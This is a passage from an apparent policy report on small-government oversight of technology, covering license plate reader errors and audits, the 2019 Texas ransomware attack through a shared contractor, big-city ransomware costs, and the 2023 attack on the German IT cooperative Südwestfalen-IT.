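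The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over plate readers, has collected cases in which errors involving the readers led police to stop or arrest innocent people. It attributes about a third of the cases to the machine and the rest to people who entered the wrong plate or misunderstood the result. In February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a digit on an SUV's plate, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back seat. The officers took several minutes to realize the mistake.

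It is unclear whether Sherwood's police had ever measured how often their alerts were wrong. The institute found only one jurisdiction in the country, Oak Park, that regularly published its errors.

### What police say they get

Roseville's police credit the cameras with helping to locate suspects in attempted homicides, armed robberies and burglaries. These claims are believable, and a search that places a suspect's car near a crime is useful. But the list does not show how many of these cases police would have solved without the cameras.

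Flock claims that its license plate readers are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." Its own employees did the study behind that figure, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics now questions how the study was done, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

Los Angeles has better data, though its police department is much larger and the cameras come from a different vendor. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from Axon in-car cameras. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles and made 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, the plate matched but the car was not stolen. The inspector general cautioned that the records were incomplete, and the review had no comparison group.

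A small department could not settle the question with its own figures, because at Oak Park's rate, four cameras would lead to about ten stops a year, far too few to show an effect on crime. Oak Park's committee also received no reports of results from investigative searches, although the police mentioned arrests that they had not reported to it. Councils are deciding largely on anecdotes and reaching opposite decisions. Imperial Beach, California, approved four cameras in June 2026, according to GovTech's *Imperial Beach, Calif., Approves License Plate Readers* (2026).

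### Reading logs and testing software

| Problem | Who found it | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on behalf of ICE | Anonymous researchers and journalists | Search logs |
| Border Protection access in Illinois | The state | An audit of data sharing at 12 agencies |
| Border Patrol searches in Washington | University researchers | Search logs and settings |
| Nationwide search in Mountain View | The city's own police | An internal audit |
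| Improper searches in San Francisco | The city's own police | An internal audit |
| Mistaken stops in Oak Park | A citizens' committee | Reports of stops |
| Misreads in Roseville | The city's own police | A review of alerts |

Finding these problems did not require testing Flock's software. In terms of the five oversight tasks, a department with plate readers knows it has the system and receives much of the information it needs every month. The sharing data is also easier to judge than an accuracy claim. If a town allows only agencies in its own state to search, a clerk who sees "US Border Patrol" in the data can tell that it breaks the rule.

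Checking the system in operation takes more work. The San Mateo jurors could read an agency's own searches in a spreadsheet of at most a few hundred rows. Searches by outsiders could exceed 25,000 a month, so the jurors loaded those into a database. A clerk could filter the list for federal agencies without a database, but judging the reasons entered for the searches is harder. In one agency's data, 13.1% of the searches had no reason listed beyond "Investigation". The log also does not record where the results went, so it would not show that an officer who typed "theft" had passed them to ICE.

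Flock's newest tool, Audit Assistance, may help customers detect misuse by their own officers by flagging unusual search patterns. Kantra reported that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with. Somebody still has to follow up on the tool's warnings, and Flock decides what counts as unusual.

Minnesota law requires an independent audit of police license plate readers every two years, even for the police in Wyoming, Minnesota, who have four Flock cameras. In Minnesota Security Consortium's *Wyoming Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (Flock System)* (2026), the auditor checked accounts, data retention and a month of sharing requests, and found that only three outside agencies had access, each with a written agreement. Such an audit is useful and feasible for a small town, but this one did not test how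 accurately the cameras read plates. It also called the system an "effective law enforcement tool" without reporting any measure of effectiveness.

Colma and Woodside, two small towns in San Mateo County, had good oversight despite their size. Colma has about 1,500 residents, and its contract was the only one of 14 that expressly required Flock to follow California's plate reader laws. Woodside shared its data with three agencies, while the much larger San Bruno shared with 335. The jurors rated Colma's and Woodside's audits "strong", but their formal findings listed both towns among the places with insufficient audits. Woodside had help from the county sheriff, who runs its cameras.

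Departments mostly acted quickly once they had a finding. Kent, Auburn and Renton changed their settings after the Washington study, according to Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report*. Oak Park acted a year before the national story broke. In May 2024, its committee had no logs of outside searches but warned that roughly 1,500 agencies could reach the village's data through Flock's national database. Six days later, the village board restricted access to only Illinois agencies, according to Village of Oak Park's *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025).

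Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025. Sedona, Arizona, and Hillsborough, North Carolina, have also ended or suspended theirs. Evanston, Illinois, canceled too, but Flock later reinstalled its cameras, and city officials had to cover them.

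## The 2019 ransomware attack on Texas towns and the wider local record

In August 2019, criminals broke into a managed service provider in Texas and used its access to attack 23 local government bodies at once, most of them small. A town that pays such a contractor to run all its computers may have no record to review comparable to the monthly search log that a police department with license plate readers receives, even if nobody there reads it.

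The contractor was TSM Consulting Services of Rockwall, Texas, founded in 1997. ProPublica's *The New Target That Enables Ransomware Hackers to Paralyze Dozens of Towns* reports that the company claimed on its website to have more than 300 law enforcement agencies as customers. Keene was one of the places attacked, and its mayor, Gary Heinrich, explained in an interview quoted by The Next Web (2019) why towns hire such firms: "we don't have a staff big enough to have IT in house."

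### Friday, August 16

Early that morning, the attackers took control of software that TSM used to work on its clients' computers remotely and sent ransomware through it. In Borger, a Panhandle city of fewer than 13,000 people, printers began producing ransom demands. Residents could not pay their water bills, and the city could not print checks. These details come from The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*, an Associated Press story based on interviews and thousands of pages of documents.

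Amanda Crawford, who headed the Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, gave an hour-by-hour account in *Statement Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security* (Crawford, 2020). At 8:36 a.m. the agency learned that ransomware had hit eight local governments. Eleven more reports came in over the next two hours. At about 10:30 the agency heard that one town had lost the system that monitored and distributed its water. Workers there ran the supply by hand, and the water stayed clean. Shortly after 11, Governor Greg Abbott declared the state's first disaster over a cyberattack. By noon responders were working in the operations center that Texas uses for hurricanes and floods.

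The ransomware had also encrypted TSM's client list, so state officials had to phone around to identify the victims. One place told them it had not been hit, then admitted days later that it had. This may be why the official count changed. *Texas DIR issues update on coordinated ransomware attack on multiple government agencies*, by the blogger Dissent (2019), reproduced the state's August 20 update, which reduced the number to 22, but Crawford told the Senate it was 23.

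The attackers demanded $2.5 million, which The Next Web's *Texas says no to ransom demand* (2019) describes as a collective demand. Split evenly, that would have been about $109,000 per victim, a fifth of what the median government serving under 5,000 people spends on operations in a year. The city manager of Vernon emailed colleagues that paying was "obviously" not the plan, and the state knows of nobody who paid. In 2021 the Justice Department announced charges against a Russian national, Yevgeniy Polyanin, over the Texas attacks and others. It also announced the seizure of $6.1 million traceable to ransoms he had allegedly received.

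### Inside one town hall

*An Inside View of a Ransomware Attack Response and Recovery* (Dzimiela and Jennex, 2023) describes what responders found in a north Texas town of about 10,000 people after the 2019 ransomware attack. Casey Dzimiela was on his monthly training weekend with the Texas Air National Guard when he heard that his unit might have to help. By Monday morning he and three colleagues were in the town's municipal building.

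The town had about 25 employees, fewer than roughly 100 devices and a handful of servers. Most of the servers ran 2003 or 2008 versions of Windows, and they were kept in the same room as the office cat's litter box. Server passwords were at most six characters long, and several employees had no password. The town had no backup procedure and no copies of its files anywhere else.

The contractor managed the servers remotely and trained one employee on the job to do small, repetitive tasks in the building. He kept the passwords and knew which company to call about which program, so the Guard team relied on him heavily. But he had learned the work from the contractor he would have needed to check, and the office had nobody else to check it.

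By the end of Monday, the team had decided to wipe every machine and rebuild the network. It asked the staff, who had gone three days without their programs, which ones they needed first. The team then carried a USB drive from desk to desk, saving what it could. Most of the databases had survived by luck because the ransomware skipped files that were in use, but almost all the idle files on the servers were lost.

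The contractor also slowed the recovery. It held the software licenses and had given every client the same standard setup, so about 20 places needed the same help from it in the same week. Dzimiela and Jennex call the result a "log jam" and the contractor an overwhelmed "one-man shop". The second description is probably an exaggeration, since ProPublica spoke to one TSM employee and named another. The paper appeared almost four years after the attack and relies on Dzimiela's memory, but it is a rare technical description of a small town's computers by somebody with no reason to flatter the town or its supplier.

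The Guard team left the town with stronger passwords and separate accounts for administrators. It did not have time to set up a backup system, and the town still had no reliable way to keep its software up to date.

Borger was only slightly larger and fared much better. It had paid for remote backups, so it could wipe its servers and restore the data, and most city services returned within days. Its police department kept its data on site and lost access to earlier incident reports. In Graham, the attack destroyed hundreds of police body-camera videos. These places had the same contractor and suffered the same attack on the same morning, and their losses depended mainly on whether they had copies the attackers could not reach.

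### Two years of preparation

The response was quick because Texas had already worked out who would do what. A 2017 law told Crawford's agency to write a statewide plan for cyber incidents. Nancy Rainosek, the agency's security chief, told StateTech (2019) that it then spent two years settling arrangements with the Texas Military Department, which includes the National Guard. The responders trained and held exercises together. A 2019 law added cyberattacks to the state's definition of a disaster, which allowed the governor to send the Guard. The state had also negotiated a contract with a security company that any local government could use without paying a retainer.

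When ransomware hit Jackson County earlier that year, the county and the Military Department took almost a week to sign a contract, according to *Troubling Times*, a set of slides by the state's deputy security chief (Bennett, 2019). In August, a delay that long would have lasted as long as the whole emergency response.

By noon on Saturday, officials had a list of victims, ranked by the complexity of the problem and the danger to the public. Crawford testified that responders had visited every site by the end of Sunday. *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020), an award entry by the Texas Department of Information Resources, gives the date as Tuesday. Dzimiela's team arrived on Monday knowing little about its town except that it was not large, which fits the later date better. Even if the visits took four days, that was fast for 23 places across a state where one team traveled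 more than ten hours to reach its site.

Crawford put the cost of the state's response at $250,000, about a tenth of the ransom. That is roughly $11,000 per victim, excluding what the victims spent on rebuilding. Potter County lacked good backups when a separate attack hit it before August. Bennett's slides report that the county spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on overtime to re-enter its data.

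A town could get all of this help with one phone call, and its staff did not need to understand the attack to know they should call. Texas could offer the same kind of help for AI, with a contract negotiated in advance and specialists ready to travel, but it would only help with faults that a town had noticed.

### How long recovery took

Dzimiela and Jennex write that all the victims were back in full operation after a week. In its award entry, the state also described every victim as "back to business" in a week. But in early September the state reported only that critical services had returned by August 23 and that more than half of the victims were operating normally. Insurance Journal's *Officials* (2019) noted that the state gave no details about the rest.

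Bennett's slides reconcile these accounts. The state followed what he called a firefighter model, in which it put out the fire and boarded up some windows, but "entities had to rebuild their own houses". The one-week figure therefore covers only the emergency, after which the state's responders could leave. Rebuilding took longer, and some losses were permanent. Two years later, officials in Borger were still finding that old reports or address records were gone. Dzimiela and Jennex say the same elsewhere in their paper and add that the towns recovered without much of their data.

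### What the towns had handed over

The attackers got in through TSM, as the FBI confirmed to ProPublica, not through the old servers and weak passwords in Dzimiela's town. But the lack of backups determined how much the town lost, and anyone with technical training could have noticed in an afternoon that backups were missing. The town had hired a contractor because it had nobody with that training, and relying on the contractor left it with no way to check whether the work was good.

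In CRN's *MSP At Center Of Texas Ransomware Hit*, TSM's owner, Rick Myers, said that he stood by his work and that customers had "stuck with us very well". He acknowledged that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had not been on for all users, but he was not sure that it would have prevented the attack. He also mentioned another contributing problem that he would not describe. His customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, or because they had no way to compare TSM with other providers.

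Kaufman, a city southeast of Dallas, was a TSM client when it suffered its first ransomware attack in November 2018. It stayed with TSM but hired a different company to strengthen its backups. A second attack nine months later took down the city's computers for 24 hours, and the city restored much of the lost data. The police department, which used different software, lost months of dashcam video.

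Kaufman's use of a second supplier is probably the most useful precaution in the Texas record for a small government. City officials only had to make sure that one copy of their data did not depend on TSM, whose security they could not have judged. A town with an AI feature in its billing software can do something similar by keeping its own meter readings outside the vendor's system. The manager can then compare the feature's output with those readings, although she still will not know how the feature works.

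In slides on the attack, Bennett later advised governments to vet their service providers, put security requirements in contracts and make sure they can enforce those requirements. A county with a lawyer and an IT director can do this, but a town of 3,000 hires a provider for the same knowledge it would need to vet one.

The market does little to screen providers either. Chris Loehr of Solis Security, a Texas firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, told ProPublica that anybody could start a service provider from home with little money or experience. The security firm Huntress Labs had worked with about three dozen providers hit by ransomware in roughly the first eight months of 2019. One provider in Portland, Oregon, run by a couple from their house, served dozens of dental clinics. After an attack that July, it told the clinics to find help elsewhere and then closed.

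Contracts often did not specify who would pay after an attack. When ransomware hit a New York provider and the attackers demanded about $2 million, the firm left each of its 200 clients to decide whether to pay roughly $10,000. The failure of a publicly owned German cooperative in 2023 showed that public ownership of the provider would not remove the risk.

A vendor that sells the same AI product to hundreds of towns concentrates risk in the same way, since one bad update reaches all of them. In Texas, 19 places had reported trouble by mid-morning, and the state could see that the cases were connected. But if billing software began to overestimate water use in 23 towns, each manager would hear a few complaints and have no reason to think other towns had the same problem. Somebody would have to collect the complaints from all the towns to see the pattern.

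### Three larger cities

Some of the most expensive attacks on local governments have hit cities with hundreds of thousands of residents and their own technology departments, so the case of a town of 10,000 with no backups does not show that small size is the problem.

| Attack | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | About $17 million | At least $6 million spent and up to $11 million set aside |
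| Baltimore, 2019 | More than $19 million | Damage to networks and disruption of services |
| 23 Texas bodies, 2019 | About $250,000 | The state's response, without local rebuilding |
| St. Paul, 2025 | $2.5 million | The immediate response, without later upgrades |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot show which attack did the most harm. Atlanta's is the least clear. The Atlanta Fed's *Ransomware Hopefully Not Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* (2019) reports that the city refused to pay a ransom of about $51,000 and had spent at least $6 million by mid-2019, with up to $11 million more earmarked for upgrades and other defenses. *Local government cyber insecurity*, by Norris, Mateczun and colleagues, puts Atlanta's recovery spending at about $17 million, which looks like the sum of the $6 million and the $11 million. If so, much of the total was for improvements the city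 needed anyway.

Atlanta's auditor found in 2010 that the city's technology department had no money for disaster recovery plans, according to an excerpt from a report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Four years later, the city still had no plan. An audit published shortly before the ransomware attack on Atlanta found that a monthly scan was turning up 1,500 to 2,000 severe vulnerabilities and that staff were not identifying the root causes.

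Baltimore had similar warnings. A few months before the attack, its chief information officer told the city planning commission that Baltimore was "woefully behind" in cybersecurity (Norris, Mateczun and colleagues, 2020, *Managing cybersecurity at the grassroots*). The city later fired him. Residents could not pay property taxes, water bills or parking fines online for months, and the attackers later used the damage to threaten other victims, according to the Justice Department's *Iranian Man Pleaded Guilty to Role in Robbinhood Ransomware*.

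Atlanta and Baltimore both employed people who could judge their systems and had reported what was wrong. The cities failed at the last of the five oversight tasks, acting on what is found. Dzimiela's town never reached that point because nobody there could judge its systems. More staff would have helped the town, but it would still have had to act on what they found.

St. Paul, Minnesota, is the most recent of the three and the best example of what technical staff can do during an attack. On July 25, 2025, the city's monitoring detected suspicious activity in accounts tied to a backup server. Staff disabled the accounts and isolated the affected machines, then shut down the wider network three days later, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026). Emergency calls kept working throughout. The city refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers then published about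 43 gigabytes of files from a parks department drive. The stolen data included personal information on 12,484 people.

Even so, St. Paul could not manage on its own. Comparitech's *Ransomware gang takes credit for St. Paul cyber attack* quotes a city statement that the attack "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities". The National Guard's cyber team stayed for 17 days. Jaime Wascalus, the city's technology director, recalled thinking that "our people are amazing, but we don't have enough of them", according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Nearly three months after the attack, the city had restored 75% of its systems. It abandoned some old programs that it had been asking departments to replace for years.

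The $2.5 million in the table comes from Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relays reporting by the television station KSTP. More than $2 million of that paid for services, including outside consultants. Minnesota contributed $1.2 million in disaster assistance, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*. MeriTalk reported that the mayor's 2026 budget proposal included another $1 million to finish the restoration and strengthen defenses.

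Size does seem to affect the scale of the damage, but partly in the small town's favor. Four people with USB drives could rebuild a network of fewer than 100 devices in a week, which no team of four could have done for Baltimore. But a small town has no second office to cover for the first and no reserve that could absorb a bill in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Size may also help a government notice an attack in time. Lubbock County, by far the largest Texas victim the press identified, isolated the attack and recovered within hours, according to Dzimiela and Jennex. But comparing Borger with its neighbors suggests that backups matter at least as much, and small governments can afford them. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and the big-city ones are well known because they went badly.

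### What surveys leave out

Surveys of local cybersecurity mostly leave out the smallest governments. In 2016, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, working with ICMA, sent the first nationwide survey to all 3,423 cities and counties with at least 25,000 people. They analyzed 406 replies, a response rate of 11.9%. The smallest population class in ICMA's *Cybersecurity 2016 Survey* is 25,000 to 49,999, so places like Borger and Kaufman never received the questionnaire.

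Of the local governments that replied, 47% reported attacks at least daily. (The figure is 44% in the researchers' earlier summary, The Conversation's *Local governments’ cybersecurity crisis in 8 charts*.) These figures mostly count attempts, nearly all of which fail. They also depend on what each government counts as an attack, so an office that logs every suspicious email will report far more attacks than one that logs only break-ins.

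*Cyberattacks at the Grass Roots*, a 2019 paper on the same survey, reports that about a third of governments could not say whether they were under attack, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had breached their systems. *Local government cyber insecurity* cites a separate survey of cities in which only 37% kept a record of attacks. If governments serving 25,000 or more people know so little about their own systems, a town with a clerk and a contractor is unlikely to know more.

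An older survey of 466 local officials in Florida's 67 counties compared agencies of different sizes. Fewer than half of the officials said their government had countywide cybersecurity policies (48%) or had assessed its risks (46%), and 22% said it had a plan for responding to an attack. Norris and colleagues, who summarize the results in their 2020 paper, report that these answers did not vary with the size of the agency. But the survey counted agencies with fewer than about 750 employees as small, and Dzimiela's town has about 25. The survey shows that medium-sized agencies were about as badly prepared as large ones, but it provides little evidence about towns as small as Dzimiela's.

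The researchers repeated the national survey in 2022, and *Managing cybersecurity in local governments* (Norris and Mateczun, 2025) concludes that local governments on average still fail to manage cybersecurity well.

A Texas law, House Bill 3834, requires local elected officials and local employees who use government computers to take a cybersecurity course every year. The bill came before the August attack, although Dzimiela and Jennex say the state passed it partly because of the attack. A notice that the Texas State Library and Archives Commission published soon after the attack already describes the bill as enacted. A town of any size can meet this uniform requirement, and the training may stop someone from opening a bad attachment. It would not have protected the towns attacked in August, because their staff did nothing to let the attackers in.

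### Counting the attacks

Crawford's testimony includes something unusual, a state official's count of ransomware attacks on governments in one state. Texas knew of 57 in 2019:

| Victim | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Cities | 24 |
| School districts | 15 |
| Counties | 8 |
| Other local bodies | 6 |
| State agencies and universities | 4 |

The monthly totals show 28 attacks in a single month, so the count evidently includes each TSM client as a separate victim. The 23 TSM clients made up 40% of the year's known total. A large part of the 2019 increase therefore came from one morning's breach at a single company, though the total alone might suggest that Texas towns had become much worse at security.

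The true number was probably higher. No law required local governments to report an attack, so the agency compiled the count from news stories, partners' tips and victims' voluntary reports. Crawford told the Senate that the state often did not hear about incidents at Texas local governments from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit-run service that gives state and local governments threat information and security tools. As a result, the state could not offer the victims help.

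Bennett's slides give a nationwide figure of 200 publicly acknowledged ransomware attacks on state and local governments between late 2013 and October 2019. One state's total for a single year is more than a quarter of that figure, probably because most victims nationwide never acknowledged their attacks publicly.

Some officials declined to answer the 2016 survey, telling the researchers that their replies might expose weaknesses. Texas asked the Associated Press not to name the town that lost its water controls, in case publicity attracted another attack. That concern is fair, but secrecy also means that a neighboring town with the same contractor or equipment may not be warned.

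Official counts as detailed as Crawford's are hard to find for 2025 or 2026. The best recent records describe single incidents, and they tend to exist because a law required them. St. Paul published its July 2026 report under a Minnesota statute on data breaches, almost a year after the attack. Without a steady national count, nobody can say with much confidence whether attacks on small governments are rising or falling. Ransomware reports in New York have fallen, but that may reflect a change in reporting rather than in crime. AI failures would be even harder to count, because many towns would have nothing to report until somebody noticed the error.

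### How attackers choose

In 2019 experts disagreed about whether ransomware attackers picked their victims. The Associated Press' *Ransomware Attack Hits More Than 20 Texas Local Governments* (2019) quoted one who said that "ransomware is mostly opportunistic" and described criminals casting as wide a net as possible. Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint told The Next Web that attackers carefully chose targets that had insurance and tended to pay.

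The FBI told ProPublica that criminals were targeting managed service providers because they expected them to be more likely to pay to restore public services. Attacking a provider also takes less effort for the return, since one break-in reaches hundreds of computers and the attackers can negotiate with one company instead of dozens of towns. TSM may therefore have been chosen deliberately, while the towns were hit only because they were connected to it. ProPublica could not establish why the attack reached only some of TSM's customers.

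The negotiating firm Coveware found that the group behind this ransomware scaled its demands to the victim's size and apparent ability to pay. That gives a small town some protection from a seven-figure demand, but not from the attack. The chapter *Cyberattacks* in Norris, Mateczun and Forno's 2022 book on local cybersecurity describes governments of all types and sizes as under constant or nearly constant attack.

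Three days before the St. Paul attack, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about Interlock, the gang that later claimed responsibility, according to the Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack*. St. Paul had staff whose job included reading such advisories, but three days was still not enough. A town that relies on a contractor benefits from such a warning only if the contractor reads it.

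## The 2023 failure of a shared IT cooperative in Germany

The Texas towns had hired a private company whose work they could not judge. Towns can instead use a shared-service cooperative, a body that several governments own or join and that runs technology for all of them. One of these, Südwestfalen-IT, serves 72 local governments, nearly all in the south of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. A ransomware gang attacked it on the night of October 29, 2023, and the cooperative took eleven months to return to normal operation.

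### Why governments share a provider

A town that cannot afford its own technology specialist may be able to share the cost of many specialists with other towns. About 170 people at the cooperative worked on the recovery, according to *Ein Jahr nach dem Hackerangriff* (2024), Südwestfalen-IT's own account a year after the attack. Staff who work for all 72 members can specialize, whereas dividing them among the members would leave each with two or three people, too few to cover networks, databases and security when one is on vacation.

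The members also buy together. The cooperative chooses or writes the software, signs the contracts and trains the members' employees. It supports more than 22,000 workstations and about 160 specialized applications. A vendor has more reason to answer a customer of that size than to answer a town with 1,200 water accounts.

Public ownership is supposed to align the provider's interests with the towns'. *Verbandssatzung des kommunalen Zweckverbandes Südwestfalen-IT* (Dawletow, 2024), the cooperative's articles of association, rules out profit as a goal and forbids using one member's data for another without consent. State law requires budgeting and accounting programs to be checked before a government uses them, and under the articles the cooperative does this once for all members. It could vet an AI feature in billing software the same way, although a mistake in the check would then affect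 every member.

American local governments also form IT cooperatives. One of the oldest is LOGIS (Local Government Information Systems), which has run shared technology for Minnesota governments since 1972 under a state law that lets governments jointly exercise powers they each hold. Its members appoint the board of directors that supervises it. Its long operation suggests that members find it worth paying for, but is much weaker evidence that it is secure, since a provider with poor protection can run for years before anyone attacks it.

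Südwestfalen-IT's members are not tiny. Five are counties, and the other 67 are towns and cities with an average of about 24,000 residents. Many have their own IT staff.

### How the attackers got in

Südwestfalen-IT hired the security company r-tec to investigate and published the final report with names and addresses blacked out. *Abschlussbericht Security Incident Südwestfalen-IT* (Fielenbach, 2024) traces the attackers' first successful logins to October 18, eleven days before the encryption. They got in through the cooperative's VPN, the software that lets employees connect to a network from outside. The VPN had a security flaw and did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. TSM had also not switched on multi-factor authentication for all its users in Texas.

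Investigators never established how the attackers got the passwords. Südwestfalen-IT (2024) said in a January press release that they might have guessed them by automated trial and error. It also called the VPN flaw a "zero-day" vulnerability, meaning that attackers exploited it before the maker had a fix, which makes the attack sound harder to prevent than it was. Fielenbach writes that the gang, known as Akira, was targeting VPN accounts without a second proof of identity, and that Cisco, a maker of VPN products, had published a warning about this in early September, which gave the cooperative about six weeks to act.

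*Lessons Learned for Local Cybersecurity*, a case study by Schmidt, Mahula and Crompvoets (2025), reports that the cooperative also lacked adequate password rules and monitoring, and had not divided its network into sections to keep an intruder from spreading. The study relies on documents and two interviews with members of the cooperative's assembly, but the forensic report supports these findings. r-tec's recommendations for the first weeks included network segmentation, stronger passwords and a rebuilt VPN.

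As far as r-tec could tell, the attackers stayed inside one group of centrally managed Windows computers, but the cooperative used that group to deliver a large part of its applications to all its customers. Staff noticed the encryption shortly after midnight. Between 2:00 and 6:30 a.m. they shut down every server and cut the connections to the members and the internet. This was probably the right decision, but it also took down systems the attackers had not touched.

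### What stopped and how long it took

Members lost some everyday functions of local government. Schmidt and colleagues mention phones and mail, social benefits, youth welfare services, weddings and driving licenses. Some members fared worse than others, but all had trouble doing their daily work.

The cooperative counted about 1.6 million residents affected by the attack. Its figure of 72 governments leaves out other customers, such as fire departments, waste associations and public utilities. This probably explains why *Kommunalbericht 2024* (2024), from the state audit office of neighboring Lower Saxony (Niedersächsischer Landesrechnungshof), gives a count of up to 153 affected municipalities and organizations. The audit office also reported effects in parts of Lower Saxony.

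The attackers left a note claiming they had deleted all the backups they could reach and taken a great deal of data. r-tec found valid backups and no concrete evidence of theft, but could not rule theft out. The cooperative did not negotiate.

Backups had let Borger restore most services within days. Südwestfalen-IT had more than 700 intact backups but still spent eleven months in crisis mode, because staff had to check and reload each one individually, rebuild 871 servers, clean another 592, and reconnect hundreds of outside web services. Members had also customized many of the 160 applications, so restoring a program for one town did not necessarily restore it for another. Mirco Pinske, who became managing director in February 2024, now wants the whole region to use one system for each task.

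The last large batch of work was finished after eleven months. Services that members had prioritised came back weeks or months earlier, including everyday ones that Südwestfalen-IT (2024) named in its October announcement, such as birth certificates, property charges and social assistance. Knobloch (2024), in *After cyberattack*, a report for the technology news site heise online, wrote that the effects were "largely remedied" after nine months. Pinske said that recovery was faster than in similar German cases despite greater complexity, but did not name the cases.

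By September 30, 2024, the attack had caused about €2.8 million in extra spending, or roughly €39,000 per member and €1.75 per affected resident. Pinske cautioned that a reliable total was not yet available. The €2.8 million appears to cover only the cooperative, whose employees put 43,000 hours into the recovery, so it would leave out the time that clerks in 72 administrations spent working around missing systems that winter.

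### What pooling does to the risk

Sharing an IT provider can cause towns to lose their systems all at once, even if the average number affected each year stays the same. Suppose that 72 towns run their own computers and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious attack in any year. On average, 3.6 towns lose their systems each year, and the chance that all 72 escape is about 2.5%. If they all join a cooperative that also has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, the average is still 3.6, but all 72 lose their systems together in about one year out of 20, and none do in the other 19.

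Pooling lowers the average only if the cooperative's specialists make a successful attack less likely. If they cut the chance to 2%, the average drops to 1.4 towns a year, which is a large improvement. They may have to work against a bigger temptation, however. Schmidt and colleagues cite research on US counties suggesting that a provider serving more people has more openings to attack and is a more attractive target. The bad year is also worse than the average suggests, because a town cannot borrow a working office from a neighbor that is down as well. (The German towns did help one another with stopgaps, and Pinske said he was impressed by it.)

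Two older municipal providers agreed in December 2017 to merge into Südwestfalen-IT, according to the official gazette, Bezirksregierung Arnsberg's *Amtsblatt für den Regierungsbezirk Arnsberg* (2017). Because of the merger, Südwestfalen-IT's failure affected the members of both former providers, though nothing in the forensic report suggests that the merger caused the attack.

Pooling could make faulty AI easier to detect. A single help desk that took complaints about water bills from all 72 members could notice a pattern that no one town would see, provided that somebody there was looking for it. This would help with the fourth oversight task, checking a system in operation.

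### Who was supposed to oversee the cooperative

On paper, Südwestfalen-IT had plenty of supervision. This is the structure in its articles as amended in July 2024, nine months after the attack:

| Body | Who is on it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 119 representatives of the members | Sets the strategy and budget, elects the head |
| Board | 29 assembly members, including mayors and county leaders | Sets security standards, hires and dismisses managers |
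| Head | An elected, unpaid part-time official | Runs the cooperative through its managers |
| Advisory council | People able to judge the technology | Prepares the board's decisions |
| Audit committee | Nine assembly members | Oversees audits of the accounts and finance software |

A small town has little influence in this structure. A town with up to 20,000 residents gets one of the 119 votes. Towns and cities hold 18 of the 29 board seats, so at least 49 of them have no seat. The board meets in private and sends its minutes to the members. A town needs 23 other members to join its request for a special meeting of the assembly. The articles also require members to send knowledgeable employees to the committees, which a town with no technical staff cannot do.

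The attack widened the gap. Within two days the cooperative had formed a crisis group that met daily. According to Südwestfalen-IT (2023), the group included the IT heads of the counties and of the largest municipalities in each, so the smallest members had to rely on larger neighbors to speak for them.

None of these bodies made sure that the VPN required a second proof of identity. The articles require audits of the accounts but not independent security audits. According to Knobloch, citing other outlets, a compliance report by the law firm CMS found that two former managing directors had disregarded basic precautions. One had left active management in March 2022 but still drew a full salary. The other left shortly before the attack. The investigation did not prove gross negligence, so neither faces a claim for damages.

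The members' representatives could set security rules and dismiss the managers, which a private contractor's customers cannot do. To use that authority well, they needed information that they apparently did not have or did not act on. Schmidt and colleagues write that many of the needed changes were evident before the attack, and that cost and slow decision-making had delayed such measures in the past. If so, the cooperative, like Atlanta and Baltimore, failed to act on known problems.

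Public ownership had one clear benefit after the attack. Südwestfalen-IT put its forensic report online within three months, so any town can learn from it, whereas TSM's owner would not describe everything that had gone wrong.

### Faster decisions and fewer votes

The new management thought the cooperative's problem was that it had too many committees. In heise online's *After cyber attack*, Pinske complains that association committees make many decisions that managers would make elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues interviewed a district official, also a leading member of the assembly, who similarly concluded that "certain things cannot be discussed democratically within such an organisation." By late 2024 the plan was to reform the assembly and the politician-heavy board and to bring in more IT experts.

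This makes sense for a measure like a second login step, where 119 representatives have nothing useful to debate. But the compliance report blamed managers, and giving managers more freedom would not have stopped these two from neglecting security. The board needs experts mainly so that somebody on it can tell when a manager is wrong. The reform would also give Pinske more power.

The technical changes came sooner. By October 2024 the cooperative had standardized its VPN, added two-factor authentication to it, improved its attack detection and divided its network more thoroughly. It planned to spend a high six-figure sum on security in 2025. Its leaders also intended to set minimum standards for members and refuse network access to those that did not meet them. The provider would then be checking the towns, which reverses the usual oversight, but one careless member can endanger the other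 71.

Pinske also wanted the federal government to apply the European Union's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for important organizations, to local authorities and their IT providers. "Only then will the corresponding funds for IT security be prioritized," he told the magazine c't. The German Association of Towns and Municipalities opposed these duties for its members.

The problem extends beyond one provider and one year. Kommunaler Notbetrieb, a website that tracks IT outages in German municipalities, keeps a separate map for municipal IT providers. It added an entry for wittenberg-net on November 18, 2026.

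### What a member with no technical staff can check

When a town joins an IT cooperative, the cooperative does the technical work and the town's job becomes overseeing the cooperative. This mostly means asking plain questions and noticing when they go unanswered.

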